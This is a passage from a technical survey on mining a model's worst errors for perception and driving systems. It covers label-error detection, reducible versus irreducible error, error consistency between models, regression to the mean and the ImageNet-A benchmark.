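where n is the number of measurements and fᵢ is how common each measured value is among existing labels. In the team's example, a truck appears in two frames with volumes that score 0.37 and 0.39 and a speed that scores 0.21, so its track scores −1.17. A phantom object whose box keeps changing size would score lower.

The tracks with the highest scores are the most likely to be missing labels. In the 15-second scene, the ten highest-scoring tracks for each class of road user included 18 of the 24 missing labels. Across the Lyft scenes that contained errors, 69 percent of the top ten were real label errors, compared with 39 percent when the team used a hand-written consistency rule and sorted its results by confidence. On the team's own data, the difference was smaller, with 76 percent for the scores and 71 percent for the rule.

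One of the objects Fixy found was a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second between other vehicles. The vendor and the company's own auditors had both missed it. In a test of a camera detector, a correct detection of that motorcycle would have counted as a false alarm.

### Label errors that the model repeats

All these methods start from cases where a model disagrees with a label. A model that has learned the annotators' habits will repeat some of their mistakes, and those label errors get a low loss.

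Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give an idea of how many there are. They searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound with a method called confident learning. It takes class probabilities from a model that was not trained on the example in question, and uses them to estimate how often annotators give each class in place of another. It assumes that these rates depend only on the true class, not on the particular picture. The estimated rates give an expected number of label errors, N. The program then flags the N examples with the lowest margin,

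margin = P(given label) − P(most probable other class).

If a photograph has the label "tiger", and the model gives "tiger" a probability of 0.05 and "cheetah" 0.90, the margin is −0.85.

Five paid workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked a random sample. On average they confirmed 51 percent as label errors, which implies that at least 3.3 percent of the labels in the ten test sets were wrong. For ImageNet, they confirmed errors in 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged images, and those 2,916 make up about 6 percent of the 50,000 images in the set.

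Experts then reviewed a sample of the ImageNet images that the program had not flagged and judged 16 percent of the labels to be wrong. Because 89 percent of all the images were unflagged, this raises the estimate for the whole set from 6 to about 20 percent, which means the flagged list contained less than a third of the label errors. Many of the missed errors were mild. The given label and the model's alternative both fitted in 9.1 percent of the unflagged images, while the alternative was clearly right and the given label wrong in only 3.2 percent.

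Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 classifiers on the images whose labels the workers had replaced. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They attribute this to large networks learning the annotators' systematic mistakes more thoroughly. But the choice of images may account for part of the reversal, because the corrections were all labels that ResNet-50 had predicted, which favours that network and its close relatives. Over the whole test set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking.

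### The bias from re-checking only errors

A model that repeats annotators' mistakes can also look more accurate than it is after a team corrects the test labels. Suppose 40 of 1,000 labels are wrong. The model gives the right answer on 25 of those inputs and repeats the annotators' mistake on the other 15. It also gets 60 of the correctly labelled inputs wrong. The team first counts 85 errors, or 8.5 percent. It re-checks only those 85, finds that the model was right on 25, and reports an error rate of 6.0 percent. The true rate is 7.5 percent, because the team missed the 15 errors that matched the wrong labels.

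The bias is worse in a comparison between models. If a rival model gives the right answer on those 15 inputs, the half-corrected test still marks all 15 of its answers wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has this limit, because they never reviewed images on which every model agreed with a wrong label.

The remedy is to re-check a random sample of the agreements as well, of which the example has 915. If the team checks 200 and finds three wrong labels, it can expect about 14 among all 915, which puts the error rate at 7.4 percent. Because the sample is small, the number of wrong labels could be anywhere from about 5 to 40, and the error rate between 6.5 and 10 percent. Reporting that range is still more honest than reporting 6.0 percent without one.

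A detector agrees with the labels on every patch of background that has neither a label nor a detection. Checking those patches means searching whole images, as Kang and colleagues did with their 15-second scene.

### A review protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for reviewing a mined set:

1. Write down what the labels should contain before looking at any errors. Decide the smallest object that counts, which regions to ignore, and whether a group gets one box or several. Otherwise a difference in rules, as in KITTI's ignored regions, will look like a mistake.
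2. Make one list of labelled objects ranked by loss and another of false alarms ranked by confidence. In video, group each list by track.
3. Add a random sample of inputs on which the model and the label agree, including whole images for a detector. Mix them in so that reviewers can't tell which entries are errors.
4. Hide both the label and the model's answer. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested class for COCO's kitchen objects, support for that class rose by about 17 percentage points. On KITTI they saw no such effect.
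5. Ask several people simple questions. In an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, replaced "Is it a pedestrian?" with two questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. This took 57 seconds of work per box instead of 38, spread over all the annotators, and gave more certain answers. They warn that careless re-labelling can add more errors than it removes.
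6. Let reviewers discuss the cases on which they disagree. On the ImageNet panel, one person sometimes noticed evidence that the other four had missed. The panel accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car after recognising a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis.
7. Record each label as right, wrong or unclear. Only errors with a right label go on to the search for failure modes. Keep the unclear ones separate, since some inputs are truly ambiguous.
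8. Correct the wrong labels, score every model again on the same corrected set, and publish the error rates from before and after. Include the estimate from the sample of agreements, with its range.

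## Which large errors can more training data repair?

After reviewers remove the wrong labels, a mined set still contains both rare and ambiguous inputs, and the errors on each can be equally large. A detector trained on very few flatbed trailers may miss one parked in plain view, and more recordings of trailers will probably help. An ambiguous input has too little information to determine the right answer. Three laser points from a dark shape 80 metres away could come from a pedestrian or a post, and training on more three-point shapes won't help the detector distinguish them.

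More data or a better model could remove reducible error, while irreducible error remains for any model given the same inputs. Researchers also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Rarity is only one source of reducible error. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) lists limited data coverage, a misspecified model and inputs unlike the training data as possible causes of epistemic uncertainty. More data doesn't repair a misspecified model.

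### Noise, bias and variance

For squared error, a standard formula splits the expected error on one input into three parts. With x for the input, y for the outcome, m(x) for the average outcome among all cases with that input, and f(x) for a trained model's prediction,

E[(y − f(x))²] = Var(y | x) + (E[f(x)] − m(x))² + Var(f(x)).

E averages over the possible outcomes for x and the training sets the developers could have collected. The first term is the noise, the spread of outcomes for the same input. The second is the squared bias, which measures how far the average model's prediction is from the average outcome. The third is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another.

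Suppose cars in a certain kind of junction end up 2 metres left of their lane on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Models trained on different samples of driving predict 0.5 metres left on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The expected squared error is 3.5 square metres, the sum of the noise (0.25), the squared bias (2.25) and the variance (1). More recordings of such junctions should lower the variance. They will also lower the bias if it arose because most cars in the training data drove straight on, but not if the model's input leaves out the shape of the junction.

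A tester can't read these parts off an error list, because a recording shows only one outcome for each input.

### A car that may go left or right

Suppose a car will end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right, with equal odds, and nothing in the input favours either side. If a model must output a single position g, in metres to the right, its expected squared error is

½(g − 10)² + ½(g + 10)² = g² + 100.

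The guess with the lowest expected squared error is g = 0, the middle, where the car never goes. This guess is 10 metres wrong every time, so its expected squared error is 100. A model that always predicts "right" is exact half the time and 20 metres wrong the other half, which doubles the expected squared error to 200.

When half the cars go one way and half go the other, a model that predicts the middle has no bias or variance, so all its error is noise. No other single guess has a lower average squared error, yet all such cases could appear near the top of the model's error list. Another thousand recordings would not reduce these errors, because they would only confirm the even split.

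Whether an ambiguous case ranks among the largest errors depends on how error is measured. If the true endpoint is equally likely to be 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right, every single guess between those points has an average distance error of 10 metres. A model that can output two paths can cover both endpoints, which brings its minFDE (the distance from the true endpoint to the closest predicted one) to zero. Ranking by minFDE therefore leaves out many ambiguous cases that a ranking of single predictions would include.

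### What the inputs leave out

Noise also depends on the model's inputs. Suppose the model also receives the car's turn signal, and 90 percent of drivers who signal right go right. After a right signal, the best guess is 8 metres to the right, and the expected squared error is 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18² = 36. The signal removes almost two-thirds of the error that was irreducible without it.

The same holds outside driving. *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting* (2025) uses a theorem that links the lowest error any model can reach to the uncertainty left in the outcome once the inputs are known. On rough ground, apparent noise may come from terrain the model can't see. In *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026), models that received only the vehicle's state or a first-person view had much higher errors than the others on the most variable tenth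 of the data.

Poor measurements also add noise. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained prediction models on 447,000 hours of Waymo driving. The models predicted the recording car's path more easily than other vehicles' paths. The team's explanation is that the car's own position is fully observed, while other vehicles' positions come from an imperfect perception system.

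More training scenes of the same kind help mainly with errors on rare inputs. To fix errors on ambiguous inputs, an engineer needs more information about each scene, from a new sensor, a better map or a longer history, for example.

### Rare example mining at Waymo

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, tested this distinction on a detector that finds vehicles in lidar scans. They reserve the word "hard" for ambiguous objects. Their experiment used the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, and ran as follows:

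1. Train the detector on a random 10 percent of the training scenes, and hide the labels of the other 90 percent.
2. Score the objects in the hidden part by some mining rule.
3. Starting from the top of the ranking, reveal the human labels of 1,268 tracks, about 3 percent of the hidden ones.
4. Let the detector label the remaining tracks itself.
5. Retrain it on everything and measure its AP.

Their main rule measures rarity. For each detected object, a program cuts out the matching part of the detector's internal map of the scene and compresses it to ten numbers. A normalizing flow then estimates how common that combination of numbers is. A flow is a network that learns a reversible function g from the data to a simple bell-shaped distribution, p₀, whose density is easy to compute. The rarity score is the negative log density,

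r = −log p(x), where log p(x) = log p₀(g(x)) + log |det(dg/dx)|.

The last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the data. If a single number describes each object and g(x) = (x − 5)/2, an object at x = 5, in the middle of the data, scores 1.6, and one at x = 11 scores 6.1. The highest-scoring objects in the real data included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, along with a few wrong labels.

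A second rule selects objects on which detectors disagree. Jiang and colleagues trained five copies of the detector from different random starting points and computed the variance of their confidence scores for each object, counting a miss as zero. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0 give a variance of 0.19. They found that this rule picked out ambiguous objects as well as rare ones, although in theory an object that every detector has learned to score at 0.5 should have zero variance. They therefore added a filter that keeps only objects within 50 metres that have more than 200 laser points. The rule also fails to select an odd vehicle that all five detectors miss, because the variance is again zero.

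The team represented error-based mining with one rule that had full access to the hidden labels. The rule multiplies the IoU between the predicted and labelled boxes by the detector's confidence, then selects the tracks with the lowest products. It selects missed vehicles first because their product is zero.

The table gives Jiang and colleagues' results at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Large vehicles are those over 7 metres long.

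| How the team chose the tracks | Large vehicles among them | AP, all vehicles | AP, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracks added | – | 0.854 | 0.350 |
| Random | 2.6% | 0.873 | 0.355 |
| Largest errors | Not given | 0.865 | 0.341 |
| Disagreement | 13.7% | 0.869 | 0.353 |
| Disagreement with filter | 24.6% | 0.886 | 0.478 |
| Rarity | 30.6% | 0.882 | 0.483 |
| Largest predicted boxes | Not given | 0.865 | 0.498 |
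| All human labels | – | 0.895 | 0.602 |

Mining the detector's largest errors did no better than random choice, even when those errors were known perfectly. Mining by rarity raised the average precision on large vehicles by 0.133 compared with adding no tracks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that error-based mining tends to select difficult examples that don't help the model improve.

The team also ran the experiment using a stronger program to label the tracks that people didn't. Without mining, this gave an AP of 0.902 overall and 0.419 on large vehicles. Adding tracks chosen by rarity and the filter raised the AP on large vehicles to 0.571, but the overall AP only to 0.904. With twice as many mined tracks, the AP on large vehicles reached 0.612, slightly above the 0.602 of a detector trained on all the human labels. Much of the error on large vehicles was therefore reducible, though an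 average over all vehicles would barely have shown the improvement.

### How far the result goes

In the table, error-based mining scored only 0.008 below random choice overall and 0.014 below it on large vehicles. The team reports one figure per method, with no range from repeated training, so these small differences don't establish that error-based mining is worse than random choice. The gap between error-based mining and rarity-based mining on large vehicles is 0.142, about ten times as large, and is harder to dismiss.

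But rarity may not have caused that gap. The filter alone raised the disagreement method from 0.353 to 0.478 on large vehicles, almost the level of the rarity method. Jiang and colleagues never applied the filter to the error list, so they compared an unfiltered error list with methods that find clearly visible objects. Mining the largest errors within 50 metres might have worked much better.

The results for large vehicles support the same conclusion. Selecting by disagreement without the filter yielded about 174 large vehicles, compared with 33 from random selection, yet the two detectors performed equally well on large vehicles. Perhaps many of the 174 were too far away or too sparsely scanned to be useful.

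Vehicle length is also a crude substitute for rarity, because it favours any method that finds long vehicles. Choosing the largest predicted boxes gave the best result on large vehicles of any mining method in the table, but did worse than random choice overall. A test on pedestrians instead used the 5 percent that were rarest according to the flow. AP on those pedestrians was 0.038 with random choice and 0.060 with mining, but some improvement was to be expected because the flow was also used in selecting the training tracks.

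Ye, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *VLMine*, repeated the set-up with a different detector on the same dataset. They used a vision-language model to describe each camera image, reduced the descriptions to keywords, and picked the images with the rarest keyword. On vehicles at least 8 metres long, selecting by rarity gave an AP of 0.380, compared with 0.271 for selecting by disagreement among five detectors. On pedestrians under 1.2 metres tall, rarity did slightly worse, at 0.096 against 0.104. The comparison supports rarity over disagreement for large vehicles, but it does not include random selection or error-based mining.

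### When mining by error seems to work

In *TENET*, Wang and colleagues trained a proxy model on a random part of the training set, ran it on the rest, and oversampled the scenarios with the worst Brier-minFDE. They won the 2022 Argoverse 2 prediction challenge, but they never measured how much the mining contributed, so their result does not clearly contradict the Waymo study. They tested only the effects of a larger input, which improved the score from 2.03 to 2.01, and of combining several models, which improved it to 1.90, compared with 1.92 for the runner-up. Some of the combined models differed in how much hard mining they used, so the effect of combining them cannot be separated from the effect of mining.

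Error-based mining might also suit this task better because of how Brier-minFDE measures error. A car that may go left or right causes a large error only if the model has failed to consider one of the options, and training can correct that mistake.

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They scored a planner on how well it obeyed driving rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They started with 460 ten-second clips and added others from a pool of 4,141. Adding the clips on which the planner scored lowest worked much better than adding random clips. Up to about 800 clips, this did about as well as the team's full method, which also balances the kinds of scene, but it fell behind with larger additions.

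The way the planner is scored may explain why error-based mining worked here and not at Waymo. A planner loses no points for turning left where the human driver turned right if both routes are safe, so these ambiguous cases don't fill the list of low scores.

Choosing clips by the planner's uncertainty improved the planner less than choosing them at random. Dimlioglu and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities that the planner gave to its candidate paths, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. On a second, larger pool, adding the 4,000 most uncertain clips raised the score from 72.0 to 73.5 out of 100, while adding 4,000 random clips raised it to 80.4. Entropy stays high at a junction where left and right are equally good, however much data the planner has seen.

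Reliable labels should also help. In *Enhancing the Performance of Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2024), an optimisation program computes the correct controls for each vehicle, so human behaviour adds no noise to the labels. Choosing the scenarios that were hardest for a simpler model cut the amount of labelling about tenfold.

None of this guarantees an overall gain. Oversampling hard cases can lower average accuracy, as Xia and colleagues found with their planner.

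### Attempts to separate the two kinds of error

Many recent driving models estimate both kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) writes the total as a sum,

Σ_total = Σ_aleatoric + Σ_epistemic,

where each Σ is a covariance matrix that describes the spread of the predicted motion. A common way to estimate the parts is to have several models each predict a position and a variance. If two models predict positions of 10 and 14 metres, each with a variance of 4, the average predicted variance gives an aleatoric part of 4. The variance between the two positions gives an epistemic part, also 4, and the total is 8.

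In *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) found no advantage in choosing training images by subtracting aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which favors images with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. They tested this on the camera images of KITTI and BDD100K. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they ran the detector ten times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much its outputs changed. For aleatoric uncertainty, they trained the detector to estimate the noise in its own boxes.

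Their explanation is that the validation images also contain ambiguous objects, so leaving such objects out of training makes the training set less like the test set. This conflicts with the argument that ambiguous examples can't help. The formula for squared error allows for both, because an input can have a lot of noise and still have some bias or variance. For example, a detector may be worse than it needs to be at recognising half-hidden cyclists, even if no detector could recognise all of them.

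To separate out ambiguous inputs, Jiang and colleagues used distance and the number of laser points, which they could measure directly, whereas Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used the detector's estimates of its own uncertainty. Correcting those estimates against real errors improved their results. In the same study, even choosing images by the plain entropy of the class probabilities beat random choice by up to 7 points of mean AP, although entropy over paths had done badly for the planner.

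### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Another approach estimates the irreducible part with a second model. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) trains a reference model on separate held-out data and defines

reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of the reference model.

Suppose the current model's loss on an image is 3.0 and the reference model's is 0.4. The difference of 2.6 suggests the image is learnable. If the image has a wrong label, both models may have a loss near 4.5, so the difference is close to zero. The method therefore skips many wrong labels and ambiguous inputs that ranking by loss alone would put first.

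Ranking errors by reducible loss may also miss the rarest inputs. If neither model has trained on anything like a certain trailer, both have a high loss on it, and the small difference between their losses makes the error look irreducible. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) notes that the estimate becomes more accurate as the held-out set grows, but a larger set helps with trailers only if it contains some.

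If the reference model has limited capacity, its baseline also includes error that it can't reduce but a better model could, as *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) explains for a related method. This is acceptable for a developer who wants to train the current model efficiently, but a tester who wants to know whether a failure could be fixed at all would get the wrong answer.

### Measuring what more data changes

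The most direct test is to train on more data and see which errors shrink. Suppose an engineer trains a detector on 25, 50 and 100 percent of the available data. Its miss rate on trailers falls from 48 to 37 to 28 percent, while its miss rate on distant pedestrians stays at about 45 percent. Adding more recordings of trailers will probably lower the trailer miss rate further, but adding more of distant pedestrians probably won't help, at least with this detector and these sensors.

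*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a similar improvement on rare sharp turns. As the training set grew over several rounds of selecting and labelling new samples, accuracy on these turns rose from near zero to above 50 percent.

Dimlioglu and colleagues use such measurements to decide what to collect next. For each group of clips, they fit the gain in the planner's score from adding n clips with the curve

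gain(n) = a · (1 − e^(−n/τ)),

where a is the largest gain the group can offer and τ sets how quickly it levels off. With a = 4 points and τ = 1,000 clips, the first thousand clips add 2.5 points, the second thousand 0.9 and the third 0.3. In their data, clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, those from Pittsburgh helped more steadily, and those from Las Vegas helped least and levelled off early. They fitted each curve to only two trial runs. A curve with two adjustable numbers can usually pass through two points exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the gains really follow this shape.

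A flat curve doesn't prove that the remaining error is irreducible, because the model may be too small or badly designed. Baniodeh and colleagues tried to separate these causes by varying both the size of the model and the amount of data. They describe the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as the data grow. E stays, and represents the entropy of the data, the part of people's behaviour that the inputs don't determine.

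They trained 84 models and plotted the best loss for each amount of computing. A curve that levels off at a constant fitted the points much better than one that keeps falling towards zero, which suggests that the models were approaching a floor. But they didn't conclude that this floor was E, because the flattening could also have come from the limited size of the dataset, repeated passes over the same examples, overlap between examples, or information lost between the perception system and the prediction model.

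The irreducible error in real data is unknown, so estimates of it can't be checked directly. *BER-PEF* (2026), a paper on predicting people's movements, tests them by adding a known amount of noise. If a tester replaces 20 percent of the labels with random choices among ten options, a tenth of the replacements will be right by chance, so about 18 percent of all labels become wrong in a way that no model can predict. A sound estimate of the irreducible error should rise accordingly. This test shows whether the estimate responds correctly to added noise, but not how much noise the original recordings contain.

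## Are examples that are hard for one model hard for others?

A team that has mined one model's failures may want to test other models on them. The scores depend heavily on which model the failures came from.

### Circular selection

Suppose classifiers A and B are each right on 900 of 1,000 images, and their errors are independent. A tester collects the 100 images that A got wrong. A scores 0 on this set by construction. B is wrong on about a tenth of these images, just as it is on the full set, so it scores about 90 percent even though the two classifiers are equally good. If the tester had collected B's failures instead, the scores would be reversed.

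Pooling both sets of failures treats A and B equally but puts both at a disadvantage against other models. A and B share about 10 failures, so the pool holds about 190 images. Each model classifies about 90 of them correctly, or 47 percent, while a third classifier with the same overall accuracy and independent errors would score about 90 percent.

In practice, models share many of their errors, which narrows the gap. If B copies A's result, right or wrong, on a share κ of the images, and is right 90 percent of the time on the rest regardless of A's result, then B's score on A's failures is (1 − κ) × 0.9, because B can be right there only where it doesn't copy A.

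| Share of results copied (κ) | A's score on A's failures | B's score on A's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 18% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Even when B copies 80 percent of A's results, it looks 18 points better than a model that is exactly as good.

### Error consistency

To measure how far two models' errors overlap, a tester has to allow for agreement by chance. Two independent classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time are both right on 81 percent of images and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent without having anything in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which counts only the agreement beyond this level. With p₁ and p₂ for the two accuracies and c_obs for the share of images on which the models are both right or both wrong,

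c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)  and  κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

κ is 0 when the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images.

Suppose that A and B, each with 100 failures in 1,000 images, have 55 failures in common. Each fails alone on 45 images, and both are right on 855. The observed agreement is 0.91, and κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. B is right on 45 of A's 100 failures, as the table predicts for a κ of 0.5. The prediction matches because κ equals the share of copied responses whenever the two models have the same accuracy, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

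κ is harder to interpret when the two models' accuracies differ. If model A is right on 90 percent of images, model B is right on 70 percent, and B fails on every image that A fails on, the observed agreement is 0.80, the expected agreement is 0.66, and κ is only 0.41. A low κ between a strong and a weak model therefore doesn't mean that the weak model is right on the images the strong one gets wrong. The share of A's failures on which B also fails measures this directly.

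Estimates of κ are also imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the 95 percent interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. They concluded that many published differences between vision models were too small to be statistically significant.

### What image classifiers find hard

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks trained on ImageNet with one another and with people. The test images included silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three kinds, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and depth. But on the shape-and-texture pictures, κ averaged 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, compared with 0.331 between pairs of people.

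If one of these networks misclassifies an image, another probably will too, but people may find the image easy. All 16 networks were trained on the same photographs, which may explain some of the similarity. Some of the tests used only 160 images, too few to estimate κ precisely.

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding (2021) found that all the models in one comparison correctly classified the same 46.0 percent of ImageNet's validation images and misclassified the same 11.5 percent, even after allowing for label errors. The models' results differed only on the remaining 42.5 percent. If one of these models misclassified 25 percent of the images, nearly half of its errors were on images that every other model also misclassified. Shared errors can show what a family of models lacks, but they can't help a team choose between models in that family. People asked to guess which images were easy or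 impossible for the networks were right 81.4 percent of the time.

Albiero, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models*, asked whether a small, cheap model could find the images that are hard for a large one. They trained three copies of ResNet-50 from different random starting points and saved each copy's class probabilities after every pass through the training data. An image's confusion score is

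s = (1/T) · Σₜ [ − Σ_c p̄ₜ(c) · log p̄ₜ(c) ],

where p̄ₜ(c) is the probability of class c after pass t, averaged over the three copies, and T is the number of passes, here 100. The part in square brackets is the entropy. For two classes, it is 0.10 when the copies give an average of 0.98 to one of them, and 0.69 when they are evenly split.

ResNet-50 and the much deeper ResNet-152 ranked the ImageNet images in a very similar order. The order was somewhat less similar for RegNet, which has a different design. All 18 publicly available classifiers that the team then tested, including vision transformers, a newer kind of network, made more errors on the images that were hard for ResNet-50. Larger models, however, made fewer errors than smaller ones on images with the same score.

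This is good evidence that a model that needs little compute can help choose a test for one that needs much more. However, the score is computed without labels and measures uncertainty rather than error. An image that all three copies get confidently wrong throughout training receives a low score, even though ranking by loss would put it near the top.

The two driving planners that Sun and colleagues compared shared just over half of their worst cases, where chance would give a tenth.

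### Do stronger models err alike?

The newer evidence on this comes mostly from language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 of them on multiple-choice questions. They changed error consistency in two ways. The original measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, because both are wrong, and it ignores how confident the models were. The new one computes observed agreement as

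c_obs = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o),

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. Suppose there are four options and the first is correct. If both models give 0.9 to the second option, their agreement on that question is at least 0.81. If one gives 0.9 to the second and the other gives 0.9 to the third, it is below 0.2.

Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and finds more overlap in errors between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

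Agreement on wrong answers can be very high. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models failed on 15.7 percent of the questions, while the best single model failed on 9.5 percent. But all 15 models failed on only 1.6 percent. At least one model was therefore right on about nine in ten of the questions that a tester would have mined by majority vote, though with 15 models a few of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

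If vision models follow the same trend, a strong model's failures will be a fairer test of other strong models than they would be if the models' errors were independent. But adding more strong models to the selection will also add less variety than their number suggests. We can't tell from tests of language models on multiple-choice questions whether this holds for detectors.

### Regression to the mean

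Even two training runs of the same network on the same data produce models with somewhat different errors, because training usually starts from random settings and takes the data in random order. An input reaches the top of an error list partly because it is hard and partly because that run happened to do badly on it. That bad luck does not carry over to the next run, so the average error on the mined set falls. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

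Suppose that errors in two runs have the same normal distribution and a correlation of 0.6. The worst 5 percent in the first run average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. In the second run, the same inputs average

0.6 × 2.06 ≈ 1.24

standard deviations above it. If the mean error is 1 metre and the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the error on the mined set falls from 2.03 to 1.62 metres, with no change to the design or the data. Only about 31 percent of the first run's worst inputs are also among the worst 5 percent in the second run.

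Driving errors are rarely normally distributed, because a few are extremely large, so the size of the drop will differ from the normal case. But if both runs have the same overall distribution of errors, the average error on the first run's worst 5 percent of inputs can't be higher in the second run. No 5 percent of inputs can have a higher average error in the second run than that run's own worst 5 percent, and the worst 5 percent have the same average error in both runs.

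This can make a useless change look like a success. Suppose a team mines its model's errors, adds some training data, retrains, and finds that the average error on the mined set has fallen from 2.03 to 1.50 metres. Retraining with the old recipe would have lowered the error to 1.62 metres, so the new data account for only 0.12 metres of the 0.53-metre drop. The team can measure the data's effect by also retraining the old version from a new random start and comparing the two new models.

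Selecting on the average error of several runs also helps. In the same example, the worst 5 percent by average error over four runs lie 1.73 standard deviations above the mean in those runs and 1.48 above it in a fifth run. The drop is about 14 percent, compared with 40 percent when selecting on a single run.

Models that generate their answers partly at random show some of the same variation without any retraining. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models three times each on 300 images, asking them to follow paths and report a sequence of eight colours. The κ between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. If a model is right half the time and has a κ of 0.64, a second run will correctly answer about 18 percent of the images the first run failed on. Most failures persisted, however, and when two runs failed on the same image, they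 gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model.

### ImageNet-A

The best-known set of mined photographs is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. The photographs are unaltered. They built the set as follows:

1. Choose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out those that are easily confused, so that any mistake is a serious one.
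2. Download photographs of these classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, using the labels that the sites' users had given them.
3. Run two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph. Discard the photograph if either classifier gets any crop right, or gives the correct class a probability above 15 percent.
4. Keep at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx.
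5. Have graduate students pick out clear photographs that show only one of the classes.

The team downloaded 81,413 photographs for the dragonfly class. Filtering with the classifiers reduced these to 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452. The students chose 80 of those. The full dataset has 7,500 photographs.

The table shows how several models did on it. The figures for the last three come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which presents a family of image models from Meta.

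| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| The two ResNet-50s used for filtering | 0%, by construction |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% |
| CoCa | 90.2% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 90.5% |
| PE-core G | 92.6% |

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 percent on normal ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people get about 90 percent on ImageNet-A itself. A newly trained ResNet-50 did almost as badly on ImageNet-A as the two classifiers used to select the photographs, so regression to the mean was small. This is probably because the filter was strict, keeping only photographs that both classifiers got wrong on all ten crops. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, did no better, so it shared nearly all of these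 failures.

But not every model shared these failures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and found a sharp bend at the level of ResNet-50. Weaker classifiers scored close to chance (0.5 percent with 200 classes). Above the bend, each extra point on ordinary photographs came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A, so a small general improvement could look much larger on the mined set. Test sets not filtered this way showed a smaller initial drop in accuracy, but later models recovered it more slowly.

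By 2025 the best models had reached the estimated human level on ImageNet-A. They score higher on it than on ordinary ImageNet, where they score between 85 and 87 percent, but ordinary ImageNet has all 1,000 classes, including many that look alike. ImageNet-A can still separate smaller models that have similar scores on ordinary ImageNet. SigLIP2-B/16 and PE-core B score 78.2 and 78.4 percent on ordinary ImageNet, but 55.0 and 62.4 percent on ImageNet-A.

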